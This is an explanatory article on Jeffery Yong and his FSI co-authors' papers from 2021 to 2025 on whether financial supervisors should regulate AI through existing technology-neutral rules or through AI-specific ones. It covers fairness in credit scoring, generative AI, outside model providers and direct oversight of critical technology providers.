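# Jeffery Yong on technology-neutral and AI-specific financial regulation, 2021 to 2025

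## Jeffery Yong, the Financial Stability Institute and the choice between two kinds of rules

Jeffery Yong is an actuary who works on banking and insurance regulation at the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) in Basel. The FSI is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as their bank and meeting place. Between 2021 and 2025 Yong co-wrote three FSI papers on how financial authorities should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Banks and insurers had already used AI for years to spot fraud, answer customers' questions and help decide who gets a loan or an insurance policy and at what price. Supervisors could apply their existing rules on firms' models, lending and treatment of customers to these systems, or they could write rules for AI alone. Yong and his co-authors lean towards the existing rules, with exceptions that differ from paper to paper.

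### Yong, the FSI and the three papers

Yong is a Principal Adviser. According to his BIS profile page, he is mainly responsible for the FSI's online courses and also writes papers on insurance, technology and climate risk. He previously held actuarial positions at the Central Bank of Malaysia and worked in the secretariat of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). He now represents the BIS on an IAIS committee.

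The FSI dates from 1998. According to the BIS's *About the FSI*, its mandate is to help supervisors around the world strengthen their financial systems, which it does by supporting them as they put global standards into practice. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes those standards for banks and the IAIS writes them for insurers, but they bind a firm only once its own country has put them into national law or regulation. An FSI paper carries even less weight, because a supervisor may take it up or ignore it. However, the FSI's advisory board includes people who could act on its papers, among them the chair of the Basel Committee and the heads of bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank.

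Jermy Prenio, a colleague at the FSI, co-wrote all three papers with Yong. The two wrote *Humans keeping AI in check* (August 2021) on their own. Juan Carlos Crisanto of the BIS and Cris Benson Leuterio of the Philippine central bank joined them for *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (December 2024), and Fernando Pérez-Cruz and Fernando Restoy joined them for *Managing explanations* (September 2025). Restoy had authorised the two earlier papers as the FSI's chair.

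Each paper carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS or the Basel-based committees. None of the papers shows who drafted which passage, so a claim in the 2024 paper is the joint work of its four authors and can't be credited to Yong alone.

One text is in Yong's name alone, *Beyond I, Robot* (2021), his testimony of 13 October 2021 to the AI task force of the US House Financial Services Committee. He told the task force that he was there voluntarily and in a personal capacity. But he was presenting the paper he wrote with Prenio, for which the two had examined 19 policy documents from 16 national or regional authorities and two international organisations. He spoke more than a year before ChatGPT was launched, and the testimony does not cover generative AI (AI that produces new content, such as text or images, in response to a request) or banks'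 dependence on outside companies for their models. On both subjects, he has put his name only to joint papers.

### What financial rules already cover

Prudential regulation aims to keep banks, insurers and the financial system solvent and stable. Conduct regulation governs how financial firms treat their customers. A single AI model can create both prudential and conduct risks. The prudential risks that Crisanto and colleagues list include a model that underestimates how likely borrowers are to default. Their conduct risks include a model that discriminates because its data are biased, or that exploits customers' vulnerability to charge them unfair prices.

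Two sets of international principles sit above the national rules. The 29 Basel Core Principles, summarised in the BIS's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), are the minimum global standards for the prudential regulation and supervision of banks. The 24 Insurance Core Principles, described in the BIS's *Insurance Core Principles* (2021), are the equivalent framework for insurers and also cover conduct.

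Much of prudential regulation concerns capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders suffer. The Basel minimum for a bank is 8% of its assets, with each asset multiplied by a risk weight. A €100,000 loan with a risk weight of 75% needs €6,000 of capital; at a weight of 50% it needs €4,000. Many banks take their weights from the rulebook. Others use a regulatory capital model, a firm's own model, approved by its supervisor, for calculating the minimum capital it must hold. For loans, such a model estimates how likely borrowers are to default.

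Low estimates save the bank money, so the conditions are strict. Prenio and Yong write that the method must be conceptually sound and predict well, and that the bank must check its data for accuracy and completeness. The bank must also test the model regularly, for instance by comparing predictions with outcomes. It must document how staff combine the model's results with their own judgement, and track the cases in which they override the model.

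Model risk management covers how a firm builds, checks and monitors its models, including the many that have nothing to do with capital. Developers document each model's theory, assumptions and limits, and people outside that team judge whether it suits its purpose. The firm then monitors how the model performs in use, and the board and senior management are accountable for the whole process. Basel Core Principle 15 requires independent validation and testing of banks' risk models but gives little detail on how to do this. That detail comes from national authorities, few of which have provided it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

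Proportionality means making requirements stricter as the possible harm from a use of AI grows. (In the Basel Core Principles, the word has the wider meaning of fitting supervision to a bank's risk profile and its importance to the financial system.) Prenio and Yong sketched how a supervisor might apply it. A customer support chatbot would face general governance rules plus requirements on fairness, ethics and data privacy. A model that assesses creditworthiness would count as "high impact" and face stricter versions of these requirements, along with more scrutiny from conduct supervisors. A regulatory capital model would also face strict requirements, but from prudential supervisors, and the bank would not have to explain the model to customers. A supervisor can apply proportionality to either existing rules or new ones, so the principle does not settle which to use.

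### Four options

Technology-neutral regulation applies to an activity or risk in the same way whatever technology a firm uses. In a footnote, Crisanto and colleagues define a technology-neutral approach as one that "does not differentiate between the different technologies, whether AI or not". An AI-specific rule is a binding requirement that applies only because a system counts as AI.

A technology-neutral rule can be harder to meet with some technologies than with others. A requirement that staff understand a model, for example, is easy to meet when the model is a short table of points and very hard when it is a network with thousands of parameters. Supervisors who want to ease that difficulty but keep the neutral rule can issue AI-specific guidance, which explains how firms should meet requirements when they use AI. This guidance is non-binding and leaves the rules unchanged, so an authority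 can publish it and still describe its approach as technology-neutral.

Debates about "regulating AI in finance" often run together four options:

| Option | Is there a binding text on AI? | Whom does it cover? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules unchanged | No | Everyone the existing rules cover | A supervisor that applies its general model rules to AI and publishes nothing further |
| Existing rules with AI-specific guidance | No | Financial firms | High-level principles from the Hong Kong and Singapore authorities; UK authorities' clarification of how existing rules apply |
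| Binding AI rules for finance | Yes | Financial firms | Qatar Central Bank; several US state insurance regulators |
| AI laws covering all industries | Yes | Organisations in any sector that supply or use the AI systems concerned | EU AI Act |

A text's title is a poor guide to how it should be classified. The Qatar Central Bank calls its document a guideline, but Crisanto and colleagues class it as a regulation, with specific rules that firms need to follow. They also use the heading "cross-sectoral AI-specific guidance" for both voluntary principles and binding laws. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, published a model bulletin in 2023 that a state can turn into either law or guidelines. A more reliable test is whether a firm can violate the text itself or only the older rule it is based on.

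More than one option can also apply at once. A bank may have duties under both general model rules and an AI law, and then need guidance on how the two fit together.

### One credit score, four sets of duties

A bank that lends to individuals might use a credit score that adds up points for income, existing debts and missed payments, so anyone in the credit department can see why an applicant fell short. The bank might then replace that score with a machine-learning model, trained on past loans to predict default by combining hundreds of pieces of information.

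If existing rules stay unchanged, the bank acquires no new duties, but it must still validate and test the model independently. If the score feeds into its regulatory capital model, a change this large will typically require new approval from its supervisor. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars the bank from discriminating by race, religion, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds, and requires it to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. These duties also applied to the points score, but complying now takes more work. The bank has to reconstruct the reason for a refusal, which it used to read directly from the points, from a model whose inner workings its own staff may not understand.

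Supervisors can keep **existing rules and add AI-specific guidance**, which leaves the duties the same but clarifies what they require. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular in 2022 on what a refusal letter must contain when a credit decision rests on a complex algorithm. Guidance can also clarify when a model that keeps learning from new data has changed enough to need approval again. Prenio and Yong argue that it makes no sense to treat an adjustment as a change unless the model's performance or outputs shift significantly. A third issue is explainability, the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, addressed this in a 2021 handbook. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under the handbook, someone has to determine whether the level of explainability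 is appropriate to the model's use.

Guidance is easy to withdraw. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick, lists the OCC's handbook on model risk among the texts they rescinded. They also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models, which shows that supervisors were issuing advice on this one kind of model long before the current interest in AI.

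The replacement is narrower. In its covering letter to the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to carry out tasks on their own), according to the consultancy Patomak's note *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a large US bank's machine-learning score. American Banker quotes the agencies as saying they left out the other models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance thus distinguishes between technologies. It would not help a bank that used a generative model to make the same lending decision, though the ban on discrimination would still apply.

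**Binding AI rules for finance.** These rules give the bank extra duties because the new model is AI. Under the Qatar Central Bank's text, the person who oversees a high-risk AI system must have the tools and authority to intervene or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The bank's records should include the versions of the model's code and the original data set behind it. A system is high-risk if it could significantly damage the bank's operations or the financial system, and a model that decides most of a bank's lending plausibly could. The US state insurance rules would not cover this example because they apply to insurers.

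Some AI laws cover all industries. Lawmakers write them with employers, schools and police forces in mind as well as lenders, and a financial supervisor may have to enforce provisions it did not draft. The EU AI Act classes the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which adds duties including human oversight of the system and logs of its operation. Banks already do some of this under their own model rules, so the Act gives some existing duties a second legal basis.

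The added duties, in Qatar or under a general AI law, depend on whether the model counts as AI, which is less obvious than the example suggests. Crisanto and colleagues warn that broad definitions may include "basic" statistical models the industry has used for many years. The European Commission's draft of April 2021, which Prenio and Yong summarise in an annex, included "statistical approaches" in its list of AI techniques. Under that wording, the points score could already have counted as AI, in which case the bank would have owed the added duties before it replaced the score.

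## 2021: existing rules cover most AI risks, with a gap on fairness

In August 2021, there was no international standard or guidance written for AI in finance. Prenio and Yong examined how far the rules for older models could also cover AI. They concluded that those rules could deal with most of the issues AI raises, but that fairness needed more work, especially in banking.

### How they compared the rules

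They gathered policy documents from financial authorities in nine jurisdictions, six of them European. They added some that apply to every industry, such as the AI principles of the G20 and those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the 19 documents were discussion papers or broad principles, and only the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act was draft legislation. They also interviewed four authorities: the European Banking Authority, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority.

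Prenio and Yong then compared the expectations for AI in these documents with supervisors' existing expectations for "traditional models", meaning non-AI models that authorities had examined or written guidelines for. The five recurring themes were reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. The grouping is Prenio and Yong's own, since authorities use different terms and may, for example, treat reliability as part of fairness.

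Because this was a comparison of texts, it could show that a rule's wording covers an AI model, but not that any supervisor had successfully applied the rule to one.

### Reliability, accountability, transparency and ethics

Under the Basel and Insurance Core Principles, banks and insurers already have to check that their risk models are reliable. The AI documents call for much the same work: validating the model, choosing measures of accuracy, checking the data and updating the model over time. But they present reliability mainly as a way to avoid harming customers, for example through a model that discriminates because its data are biased.

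Existing standards also provide a basis for accountability, but AI changes the role of human judgement. The capital rules treat an override of the model as an exception to track, whereas the AI documents treat human intervention as a safeguard. A person may take part in the decisions ("human-in-the-loop") or step in during design and later reviews ("human-on-the-loop"). Some authorities also want firms to answer to the people affected. Under the Singapore authority's 2018 principles, for instance, firms should give customers a way to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and have them reviewed. Prenio and Yong point out that this isn't wholly new, because Americans can already demand their credit report and have mistakes corrected.

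Existing rules also require transparency inside the firm. An insurer must document the design and assumptions of its capital model, and similar rules apply to banks. The use of AI adds an expectation that firms will be transparent with customers as well. A firm should tell an applicant that AI drove the decision, what data it used, how the data affected the result and what the consequences are.

Ethics is broader than fairness, since a firm can exploit or harm customers without discriminating, for example by using illegally obtained information. Insurance standards mention ethics throughout. Only one Basel Core Principle, on the abuse of financial services, mentions it, but the Basel Committee's separate papers on governance and compliance expect boards to set standards of honesty and integrity. Prenio and Yong found a stronger emphasis on ethics in the AI documents. They also note that firms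 must ask whether to use AI for a given purpose at all, a question that seldom arises with an ordinary model.

Outside the five themes, they looked at data privacy, dependence on third parties and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through disruptions). They wrote that existing laws, standards or guidance "sufficiently cover" all three. For third parties, they cited international principles on outsourcing from 2005, the Basel Committee's newer principles on resilience, and the capital rules, which require a bank to document even the models it buys. Their one reservation was about concentration risk. If many firms depend on a few suppliers, as they do for cloud computing, one supplier's failure can hurt them all.

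The word "sufficiently" looks too strong even when judged against the rest of their paper. A few pages later they write that outsourcing AI poses "unique challenges", because a supplier's intellectual property rights may limit what the bank can do and the bank may lack the skills to bring the work back in-house. Making a bank fully responsible for a model it bought doesn't give it the means to inspect that model. Yong and his co-authors returned to the subject of outside providers in 2024.

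### The gap on fairness

The authorities mostly describe fairness as avoiding discriminatory outcomes. Insurance standards come fairly close to requiring this. Most insurance supervisors have an explicit mandate over conduct, and Insurance Core Principle 19 requires insurers to have policies for treating customers fairly and to consider the interests of different types of consumers when designing products.

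The Basel standards are prudential and do not deal with fairness directly. The only provisions Prenio and Yong found in them that a supervisor might use for fairness were the rule that a bank must check whether its data are appropriate for rating borrowers and the general duty to have sound governance. A lending model could therefore meet the Basel requirements and still treat a group of applicants unfairly. They cite an example from Luxembourg's financial regulator, in which a model gives low scores to people from an underrepresented group because it has learnt that such applicants received few loans in the past.

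In some places consumer protection law fills the gap. The EU, South Africa and the United States all have laws against discrimination that apply to lending. Elsewhere the law may not mention discrimination. Ardic, Ibrahim and Mylenko's 2011 survey of consumer protection laws did not include it among the four basic areas of fair treatment, which were deceptive advertising, abusive debt collection, high-pressure selling and breaches of confidentiality.

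Prenio and Yong wanted the laws to make non-discrimination explicit. That would give financial authorities a legal basis for guidance on AI and a starting point for defining fairness. Authorities would also judge decisions by AI, traditional models and people against the same standard. This common standard matters most for the choice between technology-neutral and AI-specific rules, because a bank could avoid a ban that applied only to AI by going back to its points score or its loan officers, who can be just as biased. Their proposed remedy is therefore technology-neutral, and it addresses a gap on fairness that existed before AI drew attention to it.

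An explicit ban would still not settle what counts as fair, because there are more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness and they can conflict. Suppose 10% of applicants in one group would default and 20% in another. In both groups, a lender's model refuses 80% of the people who would default and 10% of those who would repay. The error rates are equal, but the model refuses 17% of the first group and 24% of the second. If the lender equalises the refusal rates, the error rates will differ.

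Some authorities let each firm choose its own fairness objective, much as it chooses how much risk to take. Prenio and Yong thought this appropriate, but warned that some firms would struggle to define fairness and that the resulting definitions might fall short of what consumers expect. Some biases are also widely accepted, such as when an insurer tracks driving and charges careful drivers less.

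### Sorting AI by what it is used for

Under the proportionality scheme that Prenio and Yong sketched, every AI model in a financial firm is subject to general governance and risk management guidelines, including data privacy law, and to routine prudential supervision. If the model is customer-facing, the supervisor then asks whether its impact is high or low. If it isn't, the supervisor asks whether the firm needs approval to use it.

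| | Support chatbot | Credit assessment | Regulatory capital model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second question | Low impact | High impact | Needs supervisory approval |
| Requirements on top of the common base | Fairness, ethics and data privacy | Stricter rules on these and on reliability, accountability and transparency, including towards customers | Stricter rules on reliability, accountability and transparency, but not towards customers |
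| Extra supervision | Routine work of conduct supervisors | Closer scrutiny by conduct supervisors; industry-wide reviews | Closer scrutiny by prudential supervisors; industry-wide reviews |

An internal administrative tool that needs no approval gets only the common base.

"Customer-facing" is a slightly misleading label, since an applicant never sees the model that assesses credit. A model counts as customer-facing if its result affects a customer. The scheme also doesn't address models with two uses. A bank may use one model's estimate of default both to decide on loans and to calculate capital, and that model would presumably have to meet both sets of stricter requirements.

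The low rating for chatbots reflects what they did in 2021. Prenio and Yong describe them as giving instant answers to basic questions, which limits the harm they can do. Yong and his co-authors wrote about chatbots again in 2024, after generative AI had changed what chatbots could do.

Although the two designed the scheme for AI, its questions do not depend on the technology. A supervisor could apply it to the old points score and get the same answer as for a neural network, because both decide who gets a loan. EIOPA had already developed a similar scheme for insurers, with more governance measures for uses that have more impact.

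### Where the rules were already under strain

Prenio and Yong did not expect the existing rules to be easy to apply. Supervisors had never accepted "black boxes", models whose results nobody can trace back to their causes, but some machine-learning methods produce them. A neural network, for example, infers characteristics from its data and weighs them through complex interactions between many variables.

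Views differed on how much explanation to demand. France's supervisor had proposed several levels, the strictest requiring proof that an algorithm works correctly. In practice, that would take a line-by-line review of the code and a full analysis of the data and the model, which some firms thought unachievable. EIOPA wanted insurers to prefer explainable algorithms for high-impact uses, even if they performed worse, and to add human oversight where no explainable alternative existed. The Singapore authority saw a risk in explaining too much, because customers who know too much about a model can manipulate it.

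Prenio and Yong suggested, as a rough test, that if board members without technical training can grasp the general concept of a model, supervisors probably can too. This is a modest standard, because a director may understand that a model learns from past loans without knowing why it turned down a particular person.

Even so, they put explainability first. They called transparent, explainable models a "pre-requisite" for diagnosing problems with reliability, accountability, fairness and ethics. They accepted one partial substitute, comparing a model's outcomes with a benchmark. A supervisor can do that without looking inside the model, for example by checking refusal rates for different groups. Yong and his co-authors relaxed the demand for explainability in 2025.

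Below board level, accountability was also unclear. Prenio and Yong imagined an algorithm that systematically refuses loans to black applicants in a certain postcode, and asked whether the developer, the head of the credit department or the chief executive should answer for it. Having a person review the algorithm's results may not help much. According to the French supervisor, an employee who overrules a correct result could be liable for the error, and employees may accept the model's output to avoid justifying a different view. Prenio and Yong also saw "some irony" in using humans to guard against biases that the model had learned from humans.

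The rules for approving capital models had a different problem, because they assume that a model stays the same until the firm decides to change it. A machine-learning model may adjust itself whenever it receives new data. It can also perform worse without changing, if customers' behaviour shifts as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Firms therefore need to retrain it, and each retraining raises the question of whether the supervisor has to approve it again. Prenio and Yong would count only significant changes, but they do not specify how much change is significant.

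### The testimony of October 2021

Two months after the paper came out, Yong (2021) repeated its five themes in *Testimony before US House of Representatives, Financial Services Committee*, along with its view that existing standards for traditional models can apply to AI. In small departures from the paper, he now saw scope to do more on ethics as well as fairness, added data protection authorities to the conduct and prudential supervisors who should coordinate, and left out the call for international guidance.

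Yong answered one question at the hearing. Barry Loudermilk, a Republican from Georgia, asked whether keeping records while a firm builds an algorithm would help with accountability and transparency. Yong said it would, because "without record-keeping, there is no transparency", and without transparency it is very difficult to tell whether a model is reliable or biased. An auditor can use these records to see which data and choices went into a model, but they don't necessarily explain how the finished model assesses an applicant.

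Sean Casten, a Democrat from Illinois, pressed the panel on that difficulty. Before entering Congress, he had built an algorithm to predict a utility's revenue, and it worked very well although he had "no idea how". He asked how regulators could make sure algorithms remain auditable. Yong did not join the discussion that followed. Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, suggested confidence levels and checks that work on any kind of model. Casten doubted this would work for a neural network with a practically infinite number of inputs. Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI said the standard for an audit should depend on the context.

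He also did not speak when the chair, Bill Foster, asked whether AI should meet a higher standard than people do. Foster had noticed that most witnesses wanted minimum diversity in training data, though nobody had ever required a bank officer to have friends of different races. Aaron Cooper of the software industry group BSA replied that if discrimination is illegal for a person, it should be illegal for an AI system. His answer is close to the single standard Prenio and Yong had proposed.

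### International guidance, four and five years later

Prenio and Yong end the 2021 paper by asking the bodies that set financial standards to develop guidance or standards on AI. They thought this would be most useful to countries at an early stage of digitalisation and could serve as a minimum benchmark. They were not asking for another list of principles, as the authorities they covered saw little need for one and firms wanted practical detail.

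Four years later, on 2 July 2025, the insurance supervisors' association, the IAIS, published the final version of its 43-page *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). In its announcement, the IAIS (2025) said that existing expectations on governance and conduct remain essential when insurers use AI. Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025) reports that the association proposed no new standards at this stage. Prenio and Yong had favoured the same approach. The IAIS paper also covers similar topics to theirs, namely accountability, robustness, transparency, and fairness together with ethics and redress, but it makes proportionality a separate topic. These similarities don't prove that the FSI paper had any influence, since its themes already summarised what supervisors were saying.

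The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and standard-setters, followed with 12 practices for financial firms. It released them for comment on 10 June 2026 and has since finalised them, according to the title of the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026). The final version still has 12 practices, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The FSB also wants firms to set clear triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

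The consultation draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), supplies much of the practical detail firms had wanted, including case studies. Four of its 12 practices concern governance across the firm, six concern the stages of developing and using a model, and two concern cyber risk and third parties. The draft is less strict on explainability than the 2021 paper. It says firms should adopt more explainable AI "if appropriate and feasible", or consider other controls to compensate.

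But the FSB calls the practices a "menu" and says it does not intend them as an international standard, so they are not the minimum benchmark that Prenio and Yong had in mind. None of the 12 practices in the draft is specifically about fairness. That is understandable because the FSB's concern is financial stability, but banks' duty not to discriminate therefore still depends on national law.

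## 2024: generative AI, outside model providers and the case for targeted guidance

By December 2024, ChatGPT had made generative AI available to anyone with a browser, and several governments had passed or drafted AI laws covering every industry. Crisanto and colleagues updated Prenio and Yong's 2021 comparison of AI principles with the rules for older models, using newer texts from Brazil, China, the EU, Qatar, Singapore, the UK and the US, and conversations with financial firms and authorities. They focused on underwriting, the decision whether to give someone a loan or an insurance policy and at what price. They still doubted that finance needed its own AI rules, but they listed six areas where the existing rules might not be enough.

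### The case against a separate rulebook

Crisanto and colleagues reviewed the harm AI could do at banks and insurers and found mostly familiar risks, including bad loans, underpriced policies, cyber attacks and unfair treatment of customers. AI can make some of these worse, especially the risks that come from models and data. They also compared the new AI laws and principles with financial regulation. Financial rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already cover the same themes of accountability, reliability, transparency and fairness, so a separate rulebook would mostly repeat those rules.

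Most authorities seemed to agree. In an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, most respondents had no plans for new rules on AI in finance. But the survey only records intentions, and an authority can decide against new rules without having tested the existing ones on an AI model.

A rulebook for AI would also have to define AI. Financial regulators have no common definition, although many lean towards the OECD's, which covers machine-based systems that operate with varying degrees of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A neural network clearly qualifies, and the old points score might too. The EU's definition differs slightly from the OECD's, and other countries have their own variants, so a global bank's model may count as AI in one place and not in another.

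Lawmakers can reduce the problem by regulating only risky uses, which leaves out systems that summarise meetings. But this doesn't help with the points score, because deciding who gets a loan is a high-risk use however simple the method. "It is hard to regulate something that is in flux," Crisanto and colleagues write, and they would rather authorities aimed for the same outcomes whatever technology a firm uses. A loose definition does less damage in a survey than in a law, and they do want an agreed international definition, mainly so that authorities can compare how firms in different countries use AI. The existing data are "anecdotal at best".

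Leaving the rules unchanged also has a drawback. Crisanto and colleagues report that some banks had been slow to adopt AI because they did not know what supervisors would expect on matters such as accountability and fairness. Financial regulation is also not always technology-neutral in practice, since some authorities have already written rules specifically for cloud computing because of its security risks.

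### Six areas that may need more

For these six areas, Crisanto and colleagues suggest that authorities examine their rules and, if necessary, issue "clarifications, revisions or even new regulations". They give priority to uses with higher risks or a large effect on customers.

| Area | Difficulty | What authorities might do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | It may be unclear who answers for a model at each stage, from design to use | Set out roles, including when a person should intervene |
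| Expertise and skills | Directors and staff may not understand the systems they oversee | Say what skills firms need before they expand AI in their core business |
| Model risk management | AI models can be hard to explain, and some countries have model rules only for regulatory purposes such as capital | Give guidance on explainability; where general model rules are missing, consider issuing them for all models |
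| Data | Biased, private or poorly secured data | Check whether existing rules are enough and strengthen them if not |
| New types of firm and arrangement | Non-bank lenders may face different rules, and partnerships blur responsibility | Adjust the rules that apply to these firms and partnerships |
| Outside providers | A few technology companies supply many financial firms | Consider overseeing the providers directly, where the law allows |

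Several of these remedies are not specific to AI. General model rules would cover the points score as well as the neural network, and oversight of a large technology company would cover its cloud services as well as its AI. The paper therefore retreats less from technology-neutral regulation than its long list of remedies suggests.

Crisanto and colleagues point out a conflict in the governance proposal but do not resolve it. Banks automate loan approvals to save staff time, and a rule requiring a person to take part in every decision removes much of that saving. They are less demanding about skills, and say a firm that uses a large language model only for low-risk tasks does not need to employ data scientists who fully understand it.

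In the fifth area, Crisanto and colleagues find it unclear who should be responsible for explaining an AI-based decision when several companies are involved. For example, a shopper may apply for credit in a retailer's app, but a bank behind the app makes the decision using a model it bought from a third company. If the bank refuses, the shopper knows only the retailer, which did not make the decision, and the bank may not know how the model reached it. Large technology companies complicate matters further, since some of them lend money themselves while selling cloud and AI services to the banks they compete with.

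### What generative AI changed

Prenio and Yong had rated customer support chatbots as low-impact in 2021. By 2024 some could do more than answer basic questions. One at the Singaporean bank DBS processed loan applications and immediately transferred the money to successful applicants. Under the 2021 scheme, a chatbot that grants loans would move into the high-impact group.

However, generative models are harder to check. A conventional model gives the same output for the same input. A generative model includes some randomness, so two customers who ask the same question may get different answers. It may also have hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), which makes it hard to trace how an input led to an output. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the loans that later went bad, but it has no single outcome to compare with a paragraph of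 financial advice.

Crisanto and colleagues found that banks and insurers mostly used AI internally, and few had given generative AI a role in customer service or high-risk decisions. Firms were cautious because they worried about wrong advice, validation and who would be accountable for a mistake. Insurers seemed to have found more uses than banks, probably because their policies and claims involve more text.

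The paper is inconsistent about whether any of the risks are new. According to the abstract, AI brings no fundamentally new risks "apart from gen AI", which may cause hallucination (plausible but false output) and anthropomorphism (users treating a model as if it were human). A box describes the risks of generative AI as "mainly an extension or amplification of existing model risks", but calls the anthropomorphism risks unique. Paragraph 68, in the conclusion, drops the exception and states that firms' use of AI "currently does not appear to present new" risks.

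The difference is partly about what counts as new. Hallucination is a new form of an old problem, wrong model output, and the paper's own table lists it under model risk. Anthropomorphism is harder to fit under model rules, which are written for trained staff who know a model's limits, whereas a customer may trust a friendly chatbot more than they should. Conduct rules against misleading customers could cover that, but a supervisor would have to work out how. The choice between technology-neutral and AI-specific rules depends more on whether existing checks would catch a risk than on whether the risk is new.

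Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, has since put the claim in paragraph 68 to a harder test. On 31 August 2026, the Financial Stability Board published the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). The chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote that his most immediate concern about frontier AI was its potential impact on cyber risk. He warned that these models may change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the financial system.

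The 2024 list already included cyber risk, and Crisanto and colleagues warned that criminals could use AI for more sophisticated attacks. But they also cited a UK government report that had found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks, a finding that is now out of date.

Paragraph 68 also covers only the AI that financial firms use themselves, but an attacker can use AI against a bank that uses none. Rules on how banks use AI, whether technology-neutral or AI-specific, would not apply to the attacker's model. Technology-neutral rules on cyber resilience help because they apply whatever tool an attacker uses. Bailey urged firms to make sure they can respond and recover. He also asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of the models, which goes well beyond supervising banks. Seers of Reuters, citing the letter, reported that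 many countries have no system for managing that deployment. An AI rulebook for finance would not close this gap.

### Why buying a model is different

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted by others to many uses. Crisanto and colleagues cite estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Because training is so expensive, most financial firms buy from a third-party model provider, an outside company that supplies the model or its output.

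Their market figures are now out of date. Of 163 foundation models released between 2019 and 2023, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft owned 97, or about 60%. In a 2023 survey of 1,240 respondents from organisations in 87 jurisdictions, 78% used outside AI models and 53% used only outside models. These figures don't measure how much banks depend on these companies, because the model count covers releases rather than use and the survey covers all industries.

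The 2021 paper had concluded that existing rules on third parties were sufficient. Crisanto and colleagues start from the same rule, that a firm's board and senior management remain accountable for whatever the firm buys. If a bank buys a foundation model and adapts it to assess loan applications, it has to validate the model to the same standard as its own models. The contract should require the provider to supply test results, evidence that the model suits the bank's purpose, and information on its assumptions and limits.

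In practice, the bank may not be able to see enough of the provider's model. Forcing the provider to reveal its code could expose its intellectual property and discourage development. Stanford University researchers scored ten major developers on 100 indicators of transparency, and the average score was 37 and the highest 54. Supervisors therefore accept some indirect checks.

Technology companies have proposed splitting responsibility according to what each side controls, as cloud providers and their customers already do. The provider would document the foundation model, and the bank would be responsible for how it retrains and uses the model. The proposal benefits the technology companies by limiting their obligations, but it also matches each side's duties to what it knows better than a rule that makes the bank responsible for everything.

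The UK has tried a version of this. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) describes a Shared Responsibility Model from a taskforce of a joint industry and official group. Breeden calls it an agreed baseline for managing security risks between AI providers and financial firms, though security is probably the easiest responsibility to divide.

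Responsibility for explaining decisions to customers is much harder to split between a bank and its model provider. Crisanto and colleagues think a bank could judge a bought model's reliability by monitoring its results. But if the foundation model largely determines a refusal, the bank may be unable to explain it to the applicant, even if it documents every change it made to the model. Customers would probably blame the bank anyway. A law could require the provider to disclose its share of the explanation, but an authority would then have to identify and oversee the provider.

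The last difficulty arises when many firms use the same provider. Under indirect oversight, the supervisor relies on each financial firm to manage its provider. Suppose 40 banks use provider A and each has a plan to switch to provider B in an emergency. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but if A fails, all 40 banks will turn to B at once. The large AI providers are also the main cloud providers, so the same failure could take down other services too. For these reasons, Crisanto and colleagues see a growing case for direct oversight, in which authorities supervise the provider itself.

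### Direct oversight in the EU and the UK

In 2024, only a few jurisdictions had direct oversight or planned it. The EU and the UK have since put it into practice.

On 18 November 2025, the three EU supervisory authorities for finance named the first critical technology providers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts, then assessed how important each provider was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. The 19 providers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators and telecommunications companies, according to the law firm TLT's note *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers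 under DORA*.

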